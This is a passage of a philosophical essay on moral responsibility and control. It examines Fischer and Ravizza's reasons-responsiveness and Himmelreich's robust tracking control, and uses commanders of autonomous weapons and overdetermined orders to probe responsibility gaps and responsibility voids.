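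Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (a chapter of the 1998 book, online since 2012), therefore replaced weak responsiveness with a moderate kind. They separated receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to choose according to them, and set a higher standard for receptivity. The reasons an agent would recognise must form a pattern that a sane interviewer could understand, and some of them must be moral reasons. For example, someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a ticket should think the same of $5,000. Reactivity requires only that the agent would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. The weak-willed fan meets both standards, whereas the eccentric fan fails the one for receptivity.

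We have good reason to treat the two capacities differently. We can reproach the weak-willed fan for spending her rent because she knew better, but the reproach would make no sense if she could not see the problem. This shows that reactivity can be weaker than receptivity, but not that one reaction is enough. A fan who recognised every price above $100 as too high, but would stay at home only if the price were exactly $1,000, would also be moderately responsive, even though she would behave almost as strangely as the eccentric fan.

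The definition of strong responsiveness also needs a small repair. It covers only the nearest situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, so a fan who stayed at home at $100 but went at $5,000 would qualify. Fischer clearly has in mind an agent whose actions fit her reasons throughout. We should therefore read the definition as covering a range of situations, as Nozick read adherence.

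### Making a mechanism one's own

Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, who has always supported the right to abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon rearranges her preferences so that she now opposes it. Her new way of reasoning responds to reasons, since she would support abortion rights again if she saw a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, nevertheless say that she is not responsible for acting on her new preferences, at least at first, because the mechanism behind them is not yet hers.

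A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually as she grows up. She comes to believe, on suitable evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or praise her for them. If she has these beliefs and her mechanism is suitably responsive, she can truly say "I did it my way", as Fischer writes in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006). The evidence requirement prevents the surgeon from meeting the condition by implanting these beliefs as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such theories as externalist because they make responsibility depend on a person's history as well as her present psychology.

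Michael Bratman doubts that history matters in this way. In his view, the surgeon has wronged Mary but might still have made her someone who is responsible for what she now does. Fischer and Ravizza reply by appealing to the intuition that her choices are not her own, but they concede that intuitions about manipulation are unstable.

The ownership requirement also implies that people can escape responsibility by accepting a philosophical argument, which seems strange. Alfred Mele imagines Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody is morally responsible for anything but still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Phil is not responsible for his behaviour, because he no longer regards himself as a fair target of resentment or praise. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his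 boat goes. But Phil can still steer, since he deliberates as well as he did before.

### Which mechanism do we hold fixed?

The verdict on Brown depends on treating his reasoning and the device as different mechanisms. Any action has many causes that we could describe in many ways, so Fischer needs to say which description counts. He at least excludes descriptions that already entail the action. Suppose that after some thought I give five per cent of my salary to a charity. If we describe the mechanism as "deliberation that leads to giving five per cent to this charity", I will give the money in every possible situation in which it operates, and no reason could have made a difference. The grandmother's method raised the same problem when we described it so narrowly that she could never have seen that her grandson was ill.

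Many descriptions of the mechanism remain. Jim takes a drug because he has a literally irresistible desire for it, and Fischer wants to say that he is not responsible. "Deliberation involving an irresistible desire to take the drug" entails that Jim takes it, which rules out this description. "Deliberation involving an irresistible desire" does not entail it, but a mechanism of that kind is weakly responsive to reasons, because Jim might have had an irresistible desire to leave the drug alone, so he would be responsible on this description. Fischer rejects it because it gives the wrong result, and chooses instead the kind of physical process in Jim's nervous system that makes the desire irresistible. This may well be the right choice, but because he chose the mechanism to match a judgment about responsibility, it cannot support that judgment.

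A comparison with knowledge leads to the same difficulty. Nozick describes a student who usually takes hallucinogens when his philosophy class is cancelled, and sometimes then has the illusion of being in class. Today he really is in class. According to Nozick, he does not know this, because he might have believed it even if he weren't there, though a classmate with no such habit does know it. Fischer contrasts the students with two people who jump into a lake to save a drowning swimmer. One of them has an idle device in his brain that would have made him jump if he had hesitated. The two rescuers are equally responsible, although only the one without the device could have stayed ashore.

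Fischer explains the contrast by saying that we individuate mechanisms broadly for beliefs and narrowly for actions. The student would be using introspection whether or not he had taken the drug, so we count it as one mechanism. If the device had caused the rescuer to jump, we would count that as a different mechanism from his own reasoning. This describes the judgments we tend to make, but it does not explain them without some reason for drawing the line differently in the two cases.

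Fischer offers another formulation for anyone who doubts that a single mechanism is the relevant one. On this version, an agent is responsible as long as every mechanism that actually led to the action was responsive to reasons, under every description that does not entail the action. But if determinism is true, this version implies that nobody is responsible for anything. The mechanism can be described as the exact physical process in the agent's brain until just before she acts. That process is unresponsive to reasons because, with the laws of nature held fixed and no outside interference, it would have led to the same action whatever reasons she had. Fischer designed his theory to be compatible with determinism, so he should keep the original formulation.

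Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of how to individuate mechanisms. They rely on what seems natural, and ask readers to check whether they have been consistent and whether the theory as a whole resolves hard cases. This is reasonable in Brown's case, because anyone can distinguish a man's own thinking from a device that controls his brain, whatever they believe about responsibility. But in cases like Jim's and Mary's, the description of the mechanism is in dispute, so holding the mechanism fixed does not settle who is responsible.

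### Fear of fire

The other doubtful premise concerns reactivity. Mele imagines Fred, who has agoraphobia and has not left his house in ten years. His family have pleaded with him and offered him incentives, but he recently missed even his daughter's wedding. If the house had been on fire that day, he would have left, because he fears fire even more than going out. So there is a possible situation in which Fred acts on a sufficient reason to leave. If he also understands his reasons, he seems to be moderately responsive, and the theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele finds this implausible, since Fred did not choose his phobia and almost nothing could have overcome it.

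Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible, but they add that a responsible person need not be blameworthy, and they would not blame him. His urge to stay inside is very strong but not irresistible, and they want to distinguish him from someone whose urges are irresistible or whose brain a manipulator controls. They support their verdict by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, including those the agent actually ignores. Fred's mechanism could therefore have reacted to the wedding. In a later reply to Derk Pereboom, Fischer adds that the mechanism can be "keyed to" an incentive in this way even if determinism means that the agent himself could not have acted on it.

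It's difficult to see why someone who can react to one reason to act differently should be able to react to any other. A smoke alarm that detects thick smoke may be unable to detect a smouldering cigarette. Fred's behaviour in the fire shows that a greater fear can overcome his fear of going out, but not that affection for his daughter could have done so. Fischer and Ravizza's example of the weak-willed fan supports their view better. She reacts to a price of $1,000 by thinking about what she can afford, and she could have thought about it in the same way at $100. But this inference relies on the similarity between the two reasons, so it does not extend to every reason a person might have.

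Fischer and Ravizza do not let reactivity decide every case of this type. In another example, scientists implant in Judith, a lifelong pacifist, a very strong urge to hit her friend. She would resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Fischer and Ravizza say that she is not responsible for the attack, though Fred is responsible for staying at home, because Fred's mechanism is his own and hers is not. They acknowledge that the distinction is subtle. Since Judith and Fred both react only to an extreme reason, one may wonder why this should count for so much more in his case than in hers.

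McKenna considers requiring stronger reactivity, enough to exclude people like Fred but still weaker than receptivity. He concedes that it is hard to say exactly how strong it has to be, but a theory that claims to give necessary and sufficient conditions has to specify this.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, show how one might do without an exact threshold. On their account, responsibility comes in degrees, and agents are more responsible the more similar the actual world is to the nearest world in which they recognise and react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A fan who would give up at $300 is then more responsible for overspending than one who would give up only at $1,000. Fred, who would do otherwise only if his house were on fire, is much less responsible than either. This fits the cases better than a simple yes or no. But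 it also implies that Fred would be more responsible if his family lived next to a fireworks factory, because their house could more easily have caught fire, and that should not give them more to blame him for.

### Causes instead of counterfactuals

Fischer says that responsibility depends only on how the action actually came about, but his test for it refers to what the mechanism would have done in other circumstances. Carolina Sartorio removes this tension in *Causation and Free Will* (2016) by defining responsiveness in terms of actual causes. On her account, people act freely when their actions are caused both by reasons and by the absence of certain reasons to act differently. The fan goes to the game because she wants to see it and also because the ticket does not cost $1,000. Jim takes the drug because of his desire. The absence of reasons to refrain is not a cause, since his desire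 would have led him to take the drug whatever reasons he had.

On Sartorio's view, one cause of Brown's decision may be the absence of a policeman at his neighbour's gate. The device would have made him decide on the murder even if a policeman had been there, but it never intervened, and an unused backup does not prevent something else from being a cause. Sartorio therefore doesn't need to hold a mechanism fixed and ask how it would have responded. Counterfactuals can still provide evidence about what caused an action, but responsibility no longer consists in them.

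The account requires that absences can be causes, which some philosophers deny. It also requires a way of telling which absences were causes on a given occasion. We can't find out whether the lack of a policeman was among the causes of Brown's decision just by asking what he would have done if he had seen one, because the device would have made him go ahead anyway. We have to set the device aside to get the answer we want, and we need a theory of causation to justify this.

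## Outcomes that track orders

Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the process that leads a person to act. A bombing that a commander orders comes later, perhaps by several hours, and a machine carries it out. To say what her control over it consists in, Himmelreich connects the outcome with her order and ignores her reasons for giving it. On his definition, which he calls robust tracking control, a person has control over whether an outcome x occurs if:

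1. There is an order, O, that she can give.
2. If she gave O, x would occur, and this holds in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If she did not give O, x would not occur, and this also holds in all relevantly similar situations.

The first clause limits her to orders she is in a position to give. A fleet may sail whenever the admiral orders it to, but that gives a sergeant no control over whether it sails. Himmelreich uses the word "order" loosely. Pressing a doorbell could count as one, and an order to an autonomous weapon will probably be a description of the mission in a form the weapon can process.

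The second clause corresponds to Nozick's fourth condition, adherence, and the third clause to his third condition, sensitivity. If O means that she gives the order, the two clauses are O □→ x and ¬O □→ ¬x, where the order replaces the fact and the outcome replaces the belief. Sensitivity concerns only the nearest worlds in which p is false, whereas the third clause covers every relevantly similar situation in which she does not give the order.

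The definition has no counterpart to Nozick's first two conditions, that p is true and that the person believes it. A commander may give no orders all week and still control whether the weapon bombs a certain compound, because it would if she ordered it to. Himmelreich therefore models his definition on regulative control, which includes the power to bring about an alternative. He chooses this over a weaker kind to show that commanders have control even by a standard his opponents would accept.

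The clauses require that the commander can give the order, but not that she can withhold it. If a hypnotist compelled her to order the strike, she would still satisfy the clauses, as long as no strike would occur without the order. Himmelreich excludes such cases separately, by restricting his claim to commanders who have an actual choice about whether to deploy the weapon.

### Causes that make a difference

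On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, one lucky success is enough to make the second clause true. Requiring the outcome to follow in all relevantly similar situations prevents this. The requirement comes from a theory of causation that Christian List developed with Peter Menzies. List was one of Himmelreich's supervisors at the London School of Economics, and Himmelreich had already argued in his doctoral thesis, *Agency as difference-making* (2015), that people are responsible for their actions because of a causal relation to them.

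List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), ask whether a mental state such as an intention can cause behaviour if the underlying brain state is already sufficient for it. They answer that a cause must make a difference to its effect. F makes a difference to G if and only if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent. If F is the giving of an order and G is a strike, these two conditions are Himmelreich's second and third clauses.

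The paper's drug example shows what each half of the definition does. Patients can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 milligrams, and any dose of 150 or more cures them. One patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 did not, because similar patients who take 100 do not recover. Taking exactly 150 did not either, because a patient who did not take exactly 150 might have taken 200 and recovered.

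We have to describe orders with the same care. Suppose we describe the commander's order as "giving the weapon some instruction or other". The strike would not follow in every similar situation, since she might have instructed the weapon to return to base. If we describe it as "ordering the strike in exactly these words", the third clause fails, because she might have ordered the strike in other words. The strike tracks her order to bomb the compound, however she phrases it.

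To express the theory in counterfactuals, List and Menzies had to change Lewis's semantics. Lewis arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with more similar worlds further in and only the actual world in the innermost sphere. On this semantics, taking more than 50 milligrams of the drug would wrongly count as making the difference to the patient's recovery. He took more than 50 milligrams and recovered, so "if he took more than 50 milligrams, he would recover" would be true automatically, and he would not have recovered on 50 or less. List and Menzies avoid this result by allowing the innermost sphere to contain other worlds, including some in which he takes 100 milligrams.

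If some differences do not count towards similarity, a world that differs from ours only in those respects belongs in the innermost sphere along with ours. List and Menzies use this point against the objection that no world can be as similar to the actual world as the actual world is to itself. They reply that Lewis himself did not count every similarity.

They also argue that Lewis's semantics makes the validity of an inference depend on what happens to be true. "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply that the tea would taste sweet if I stirred in sugar and castor oil. But on Lewis's account, the inference is valid whenever I actually stir in both. This is awkward for anyone making a decision, because she has to reason about what would happen before she knows what she will do.

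The same argument applies to control, perhaps with more force. On Lewis's semantics, the visitor who presses the faulty doorbell and is lucky had control over whether it rang. If she had not pressed it, she would not have had control, because the nearest worlds in which she presses it include many in which it does not ring. Her power to ring the bell would depend on whether she presses it and is lucky. It is more natural to say that she has no such power in either case.

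List and Menzies borrow another example from Lewis. He writes a strong letter of recommendation, and the candidate gets the job. A rival who would otherwise have got it moves to a distant city, marries there, and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, this descendant would never have been born, and so would not have died. Both counterfactuals are true on Lewis's account, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, and nobody would say that Lewis had control over it. Even with the letter, the rival would never have met her husband if she had left a party a little earlier.

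Finally, List and Menzies exclude backtracking counterfactuals, so the chief who orders rain whenever the barometer falls does not control the weather.

### An ordered strike and a jammed one

Himmelreich first applies the definition to a simple case, Command 1. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain enemy compound at a specific time, and it does so. Himmelreich assumes that the weapon is reliable and that no other commander has authority over the region. The first row of the table shows his case, and the other rows show situations we might compare with it.

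| Situation | Does she give the order? | Does the weapon bomb the compound? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything goes as planned | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A headwind makes the weapon take another route | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Her radio fails and she uses a spare | Yes | Yes |
| 4. She decides against the strike | No | No |
| 5. She sends the weapon to photograph the compound | No | No |
| 6. The enemy jams the weapon's navigation and it turns back | Yes | No |

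If only the first five situations are relevantly similar, the commander has control over whether the weapon bombs the compound, because the strike occurs whenever she orders it and never when she doesn't. The sixth situation violates the second clause. If we include it, she does not meet the definition, even though everything went as she ordered on the actual night. Whether she has control therefore depends on which situations are relevantly similar. Himmelreich sets that question aside, noting that doing so is standard for this kind of semantics.

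We might ask how easily the jamming could have happened. If the enemy has no jamming equipment, we can ignore the sixth situation. If they jam the valley two nights out of three and their operator happened to be asleep, jamming was a close possibility, and the strike succeeded partly by luck. This test seems right for jamming, but it causes trouble with ordinary faults. Suppose one flight in a thousand fails because a connector works loose. Very little would have to be different for that to happen tonight, or for a bag of rubbish to snag in the chute. If the strike has to succeed in *all* similar situations, a commander whose weapon works 999 times in 1,000 does not meet the definition.

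We could exclude the loose connector by stipulating that the weapon works normally. Himmelreich's assumption of reliability has this effect. But the weapon's failure in a situation isn't enough reason to exclude that situation. If it were, the second clause could never be false, and every weapon would pass the test.

List and Menzies let context determine which situations to compare. For a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red objects, they suggest comparing situations in which it has had the same training, sees the targets in the same experimental setting, and is free of confounding influences. They also cite James Woodward's observation that disciplines have their own rules. For example, economists sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to survive changes in what people know. Orders in war have no such agreed rule. A critic of autonomous weapons might insist on including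 situations with jamming, because enemies are likely to try it, while a manufacturer might call jamming a confounding influence.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Joshua Shepherd (2021) measures control by how often an agent succeeds across different situations, instead of requiring success in all of them. For example, Bill throws darts in 100 different circumstances, always intending to hit the bullseye. If he hits it 11 times and lands within five inches of it 82 times, his degree of control is 0.11 for the bullseye and 0.82 for landing within five inches. The set of circumstances has to be large enough that adding more would make little difference to the rate, and we have to specify what stays fixed and what varies across them.

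This leaves open which circumstances to choose, but Shepherd denies that there is a single correct set. An agent might have a degree of control of 0.8 across one set and 0.26 across another, and averaging them would hide the reason for the difference. Similarly, a commander's success rate might be 0.98 on clear nights and 0.2 under jamming. These figures are more informative than a yes-or-no answer, and the loose connector barely affects them.

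To decide whether she is responsible for a particular strike, we still have to choose a set of possible situations. It seems reasonable to hold fixed what the enemy has and usually does in the region, and to vary the weather, the timing and the minor faults. We would also have to replace "all" with "nearly all" and say how many failures are too many.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A commander who fails the definition may still have control in some other sense, because Himmelreich states only a sufficient condition. To refute the claim that commanders have no control over what autonomous weapons do, he only needs to show that they have one kind of control. The condition would also be too strict as a necessary one. Suppose a sniper kills a target who might easily have bent down to tie a shoelace just as the sniper fired, so that the bullet missed. The sniper fails the second clause, but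 we would not conclude that he had no control over the killing.

Himmelreich does not always keep to this restriction. When he discusses weapons that choose their own targets, he infers that the commander does not control which target the weapon bombs, because that outcome does not track her order. The inference is valid only if tracking is necessary for control. He may be granting the point to his opponents, but the definition as stated does not establish it.

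He also claims that raising the probability of an outcome is not enough for control. Suppose that in a heavy storm a village has a 70 per cent chance of flooding, and that it is certain to flood if an engineer orders the sluice gates opened. Her order raises the probability from 0.7 to 1, but she does not control whether the village floods, because it would probably have flooded anyway. Someone who presses the doorbell with the loose wire also lacks control, because pressing it raises the probability of a ring only from 0 to 0.1, so the bell probably won't ring.

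Himmelreich accepts that one could state his definition in terms of probabilities and get nearly the same results. The outcome would need a probability close to 1 given the order and close to 0 without it, much as Roush required for knowledge. This version would again have to exclude common causes.

### An effect that nobody ordered

The definition does not refer to the order's content, so the outcome need not resemble anything the commander asked for. Himmelreich intends this to allow for mistakes. If she controlled only what she ordered, she could never control the killing of soldiers who were trying to surrender, since her order was to engage legitimate targets.

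But the definition then also covers effects that nobody has noticed. Suppose that whenever the weapon takes off, its transmitter cuts the power to a nearby village clinic and the vaccines in the refrigerator spoil. Nobody has connected the two events. The vaccines spoil if the commander orders a strike and stay cold if she does not, so under the definition she controls whether they spoil, but it would be strange to hold her responsible for this.

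The obvious reply is that the commander fails the epistemic condition, like the man who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch. This reply is attractive because it explains why she can be responsible for the next batch once a nurse works out the connection and telephones her. The weapon, the transmitter and the refrigerator have not changed, so she seems to have learned about a power she already had.

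In ordinary speech, however, control often includes knowing how to get what one wants. A novice sailor may not know that pushing the tiller left turns the boat right, so she pushes it left when she wants to go left. The boat's direction tracks her hand movements perfectly, but we would hardly say that she has the boat under control. Similarly, a weapon that always did the opposite when its commander ordered it to fire or hold fire would satisfy Himmelreich's clauses, but most people would call it out of control.

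### Control as carrying out a plan

Shepherd's definition of control fits these reactions. An agent exercises control when her behaviour matches her plan and the match is not an accident. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, as he intended. Frankie did not control this outcome, because he would rarely succeed if the ball came in slightly faster or lower. So Shepherd, like Himmelreich, requires success across a range of circumstances, but for Shepherd success means carrying out a plan. An agent can control only events that she sees as furthering her plan.

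*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) distinguishes control from merely achieving a goal. For example, Becky tries to throw a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. In one case the ball hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly off the backboard and falls in. In another it comes much closer to going in cleanly, but rolls out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control in the first case, since the ball went in only because of the odd bounce.

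Engineers and biologists use a related notion of control, for which Shepherd cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this notion, a system has control if we can model its behaviour in terms of goals and processes that bring it into states satisfying those goals. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room because it works towards a set temperature. The heating may also stir up dust, but the thermostat does not control the dust, even if this happens every time.

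On these accounts, the commander does not control whether the vaccines spoil, and we don't need the epistemic condition to excuse her. But suppose that, after the nurse's call, she knows what the next strike will do and orders it anyway because she does not care about the clinic. Spoiling the vaccines does nothing to further her plan, so by Shepherd's rule it is still not under her control. If responsibility required control of this kind, she would not be responsible for harm that she knowingly caused and could have prevented. This can't be right, which is a strong reason not to use the exercise of control, in Shepherd's sense, as the control condition for moral responsibility.

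Shepherd's account of *possessing* control does better. He measures an agent's control with respect to a goal by how often she would achieve it when a plan that includes that goal guides her behaviour. Before the call, the commander could have adopted the goal of keeping the vaccines cold, but she would not have known that to do so she had to keep the weapon on the ground. After the call she would know, and would nearly always succeed. She therefore gains control when she learns of the connection, and we can hold her responsible from then on, whether or not she cares about the vaccines.

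This gives the right verdicts about responsibility, but only by making knowledge part of control, as Matthias did. Himmelreich therefore has good reason to keep the control and epistemic conditions separate. He expects commanders to meet the epistemic condition when a weapon mistakes its target, because armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. Such tests would probably not reveal the spoiled vaccines, so she does not meet the epistemic condition and is rightly excused.

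Another idea of control depends on feedback. Dennett (2019) observes that a person who flies a drone by remote control relies on constant information about the effects of each joystick movement. He and Keith Frankish imagine moving all of the pilot's controls on board, so that no agent but the drone itself controls it any longer. Once it has taken off, the weapon in Command 1 is like this drone in that nobody else is steering it. But the commander still determines whether there is a strike, and responsibility doesn't require steering. Someone who posts a letter bomb is responsible when it explodes, even though they can't guide it or find out where it is.

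## How overdetermination defeats the tracking conditional

In Command 1, only one commander could have ordered the strike, so the compound would have survived if she had given no order. Now suppose two commanders, Alvarez and Brandt, each have authority over the autonomous weapon. Each orders it to bomb the compound at six in the morning, and neither knows about the other's order. The weapon needs only one order to attack, and it bombs the compound at six.

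If Alvarez had not given her order, the strike would still have occurred, because the weapon would have had Brandt's order. She therefore fails the third clause of robust tracking control, which requires that there be no strike without her order. Brandt fails it for the same reason. Because the strike is overdetermined, neither has robust tracking control over it, although both ordered it and the weapon carried out their orders.

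### One order or two

An army might also design a weapon that attacks only if both commanders order it to. The table shows what happens under each rule.

| Does Alvarez order the strike? | Does Brandt order the strike? | If one order is enough | If it takes both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strike | Strike |
| Yes | No | Strike | No strike |
| No | Yes | Strike | No strike |
| No | No | No strike | No strike |

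Alvarez has robust tracking control if there is a strike in every row where she gives the order and in no row where she does not. If one order is enough, there is a strike whenever she orders it, but also when only Brandt does, so the no-order conditional is false. If both orders are needed, there is never a strike without hers, but there is also none when she gives the order and Brandt does not, so the order conditional is false. The definition requires the power both to bring about the strike and to prevent it, and each commander has only the first power when one order is enough and only the second when both are needed.

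This assumes that all four rows are relevantly similar situations, so Brandt's choice may vary. We could instead hold his choice fixed. The next table shows whether Alvarez has robust tracking control under each assumption.

| Brandt's choice in the situations we compare | If one order is enough | If it takes both orders |
|---|---|---|
| He always gives the order | No, the strike occurs without hers | Yes |
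| He never gives the order | Yes | No, her order has no effect |
| He sometimes gives it | No, the strike may occur without hers | No, her order may have no effect |

If we hold fixed that Brandt in fact gave the order, each commander has control over the weapon that needs both orders. Lewis's semantics gives the same result, because in the worlds most similar to ours Brandt does what he actually did. So the difficulty for joint orders comes from Himmelreich's robustness requirement, which he needs to exclude lucky successes. But holding Brandt's actual choice fixed does not help with the weapon that needs only one order. Alvarez would have control over it only if we compared situations in which Brandt gave no order, and it is hard to see why we should ignore the order Brandt gave.

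Brandt's choice might also depend on Alvarez's. If he listens to her radio channel and copies whatever she orders, there is a strike when she orders one and none when she does not, so she has control under either rule. If both commanders instead act on the same intelligence report, they will tend to order strikes on the same occasions, but Brandt would still have given his order if Alvarez had read the report and held back.

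### Idle backups

Suppose instead that Brandt is a backup, which makes the case one of pre-emption. He will order the strike at 5:55 if Alvarez has not done so by then. She orders it at 5:30, and he does nothing. The no-order conditional is false for her, as before, but it is even harder to believe that she lacked control, since only she gave an order. Brandt is like the driving instructor who would have turned the car to the right if Sally had not.

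The difference between overdetermination and pre-emption can be very small. If both commanders give the order, the weapon acts only on the first one it receives. If Alvarez's order arrives a second before Brandt's, hers produces the strike and his has no effect. Many people would say that she is responsible for the strike and that he only tried to bring it about. But there would still have been a strike if only one of them had given the order. The conditionals therefore cannot distinguish the commander whose order launched the weapon from the one whose order came too late.

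A backup weapon need not reduce a commander's control. Suppose that Alvarez's order launches one drone, and a second follows if the enemy jams the first. The strike now occurs in more of the situations in which she orders it, and still never occurs without her order, so the backup increases her control. It would reduce her control only if the second drone would attack without her order, for instance because Brandt had sent it.

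A weapon that attacks by default is more puzzling. Suppose headquarters has programmed it to bomb the compound at six unless Alvarez recalls it. Ordering it to attack would make no difference, so she seems to lack control over the strike. Yet the compound survives if and only if she recalls the weapon, so by the same definition she controls whether it survives. Control over the strike and control over the compound's survival can hardly be separate questions, and Himmelreich's broad notion of an order might let us count her decision not to recall the weapon as an order. The difficulty returns if Brandt can also recall the weapon, because neither of them can then ensure that the strike takes place, though either can prevent it.

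### Commanders with separate domains

Himmelreich sets this problem aside by assumption. In his idealised model of a military organisation, the people on each level of the hierarchy have domains of control that do not overlap. He says in a note that this avoids the overdetermination problem, to which counterfactual definitions are "notoriously susceptible". In his model, the compound would lie in Alvarez's region or Brandt's, but not both.

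This describes some military operations reasonably well. Armies divide territory between units, if only to stop them firing on one another, and they usually make clear who is in command. Where these arrangements work, two officers of the same rank will rarely independently order the same strike.

The assumption still allows overlaps between different levels. A general may tell Alvarez to order the strike. If she orders it whenever he tells her to and not otherwise, the strike tracks his instructions as well as her order, and both of them have control. So two people can control the same outcome, provided that each is indispensable to it. But armies try to ensure that no officer is indispensable. If Alvarez refused, the general could give the task to her deputy, and if she were killed, the deputy would take over. The strike would then occur without her order, so by the definition the general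 would have control and she would not. This can happen even if her domain doesn't overlap with that of anyone of her own rank.

Redundant systems fit the assumption less well. If two air-defence batteries can reach the same incoming missile, their designers have good reason to let either crew shoot it down without waiting for the other. A drone patrolling the boundary between two regions might similarly accept orders from both sides. This overlap keeps the system working when one crew or radio fails, but it also means that the outcome does not depend on any one person. Himmelreich does not claim to have dealt with such arrangements, and he ends by asking what difference it makes that a military organisation is really a complex structure of collaboration and collective decision-making.

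### A strike that nobody controls?

Overdetermination limits how well Himmelreich's definition of control can answer the responsibility gap argument. Suppose two commanders order the weapon to patrol the same region, either order would have been enough, and it bombs the surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich replies that a commander controls the wider range of possible results that includes the bombing. But the weapon would have flown the same patrol on the other commander's order alone, so that range of results doesn't track either order. Sparrow could repeat that neither commander had control, and Himmelreich would need something other than tracking to answer him. Sparrow would need an argument too, because the definition states only a sufficient condition for control, so the case is not a counterexample to it and doesn't show that the commanders lacked control. Himmelreich has refuted the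 claim that commanders *never* control what autonomous weapons do, but he has not shown that every strike is under some commander's control.

If robust tracking were also necessary for control, the consequences would be much worse. Neither Alvarez nor Brandt would have had control over the strike on the compound, so by the control condition neither would be responsible for it. Since the weapon is not a moral agent, and we can suppose that nobody else was involved, no one would be responsible for a strike that two people ordered and wanted. If Brandt had not given the order, Alvarez would have been responsible, so his order would relieve her of responsibility without making him responsible. Officers could therefore escape responsibility by agreeing to give all their orders in pairs.

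This is absurd, and it is a better reason than the sniper's lucky shot to deny that control requires robust tracking. One might insist that the sniper was only lucky, but neither commander relied on luck. Himmelreich infers a lack of control from a lack of tracking when a weapon chooses its own target. The commanders' case counts against this inference too, since by the same reasoning Alvarez and Brandt did not control the strike they ordered. A US Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do", and a duplicate order would be a surprising exception.

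This result depends very little on the weapon's autonomy. If Alvarez and Brandt had each pressed a button that launched the same ordinary missile, it would have hit the compound even if one of them had not pressed the button, so by the same reasoning neither would be responsible. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap would not apply, because an ordinary missile does not decide anything and so is not even a minimal agent. But there would still be what he calls a responsibility void, an outcome for which no one is responsible.

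### Responsibility voids in groups

The term "responsibility void" comes from work on collective decisions. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, define it as a situation in which the actions of several people lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish such voids, which result from how a group makes decisions, from the gaps that Matthias and others discuss, which arise because a machine or a child lacks moral agency.

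Philip Pettit has argued that groups can produce such voids. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives a version of his example in which a committee of three will invite a candidate to an interview if a majority thinks she is a good researcher, a majority thinks she is a good teacher, and a majority thinks she will fulfil her administrative duties. One member doubts her research, another her teaching, and the third her administrative work. Each therefore thinks she should not be invited, but she has a two-to-one majority on every criterion, so the committee invites her. If this was a mistake, Pettit thinks no member is responsible for it.

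Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that each committee member is responsible if another acceptable action would have been better for avoiding the decision. Each member could have voted untruthfully, against the candidate on all three criteria, so all three are responsible if such voting is acceptable. Duijf and Van De Putte agree about this committee but show that voids can still occur under some other procedures. Their results cover only groups of at least three in which no member can overrule all the others on a criterion, so they do not apply to the two commanders.

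Pettit's committee is in some ways the reverse of the two commanders. All its members opposed the decision and any one of them could have prevented it by changing a vote, whereas Alvarez and Brandt both wanted the strike and neither could have prevented it alone. We naturally look for excuses for the committee members, because they voted honestly and did not get what they wanted. The commanders have no such excuse, so a responsibility void in their case would be more disturbing.

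Whether a definition of responsibility implies voids depends largely on how much power over the outcome it requires. Naumov and Tao hold a person responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. This is close to Himmelreich's no-order conditional if everyone else's choices are allowed to vary. They apply their definition to the American Minuteman II missile. After the president authorises a launch, two officers must simultaneously turn keys placed 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. If the missile is launched, the president and both officers are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the president authorises the launch and one officer refuses to turn his key, no one is responsible for the missile not being launched, because no one could have guaranteed a launch.

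If one order is enough, as it is for Alvarez and Brandt, the definition gives the opposite result. Neither is responsible for a strike, since neither could have prevented it, but if both stay silent, both are responsible for the absence of a strike. These verdicts suggest that the definition is too demanding. If one officer turns his key and the other refuses, the one who refuses seems obviously responsible for the missile not launching. Naumov and Tao acknowledge another form of responsibility, "seeing to it" that something happens, under which a president who declines to retaliate is responsible for the lack of a retaliatory strike.

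They also prove that, when everyone knows what the others have already done, a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship": however the process unfolds, at some point one person can settle the decision either way, regardless of what the others do. Himmelreich's separate domains meet this condition because they make each commander a dictator over strikes in her own region. On a definition of this type, something like his assumption is therefore needed to guarantee that someone is always responsible. But the theorem also covers decisions *not* to act. An army that wanted someone to be responsible for every strike, but not for every strike it failed to carry out, could give each commander a veto instead.

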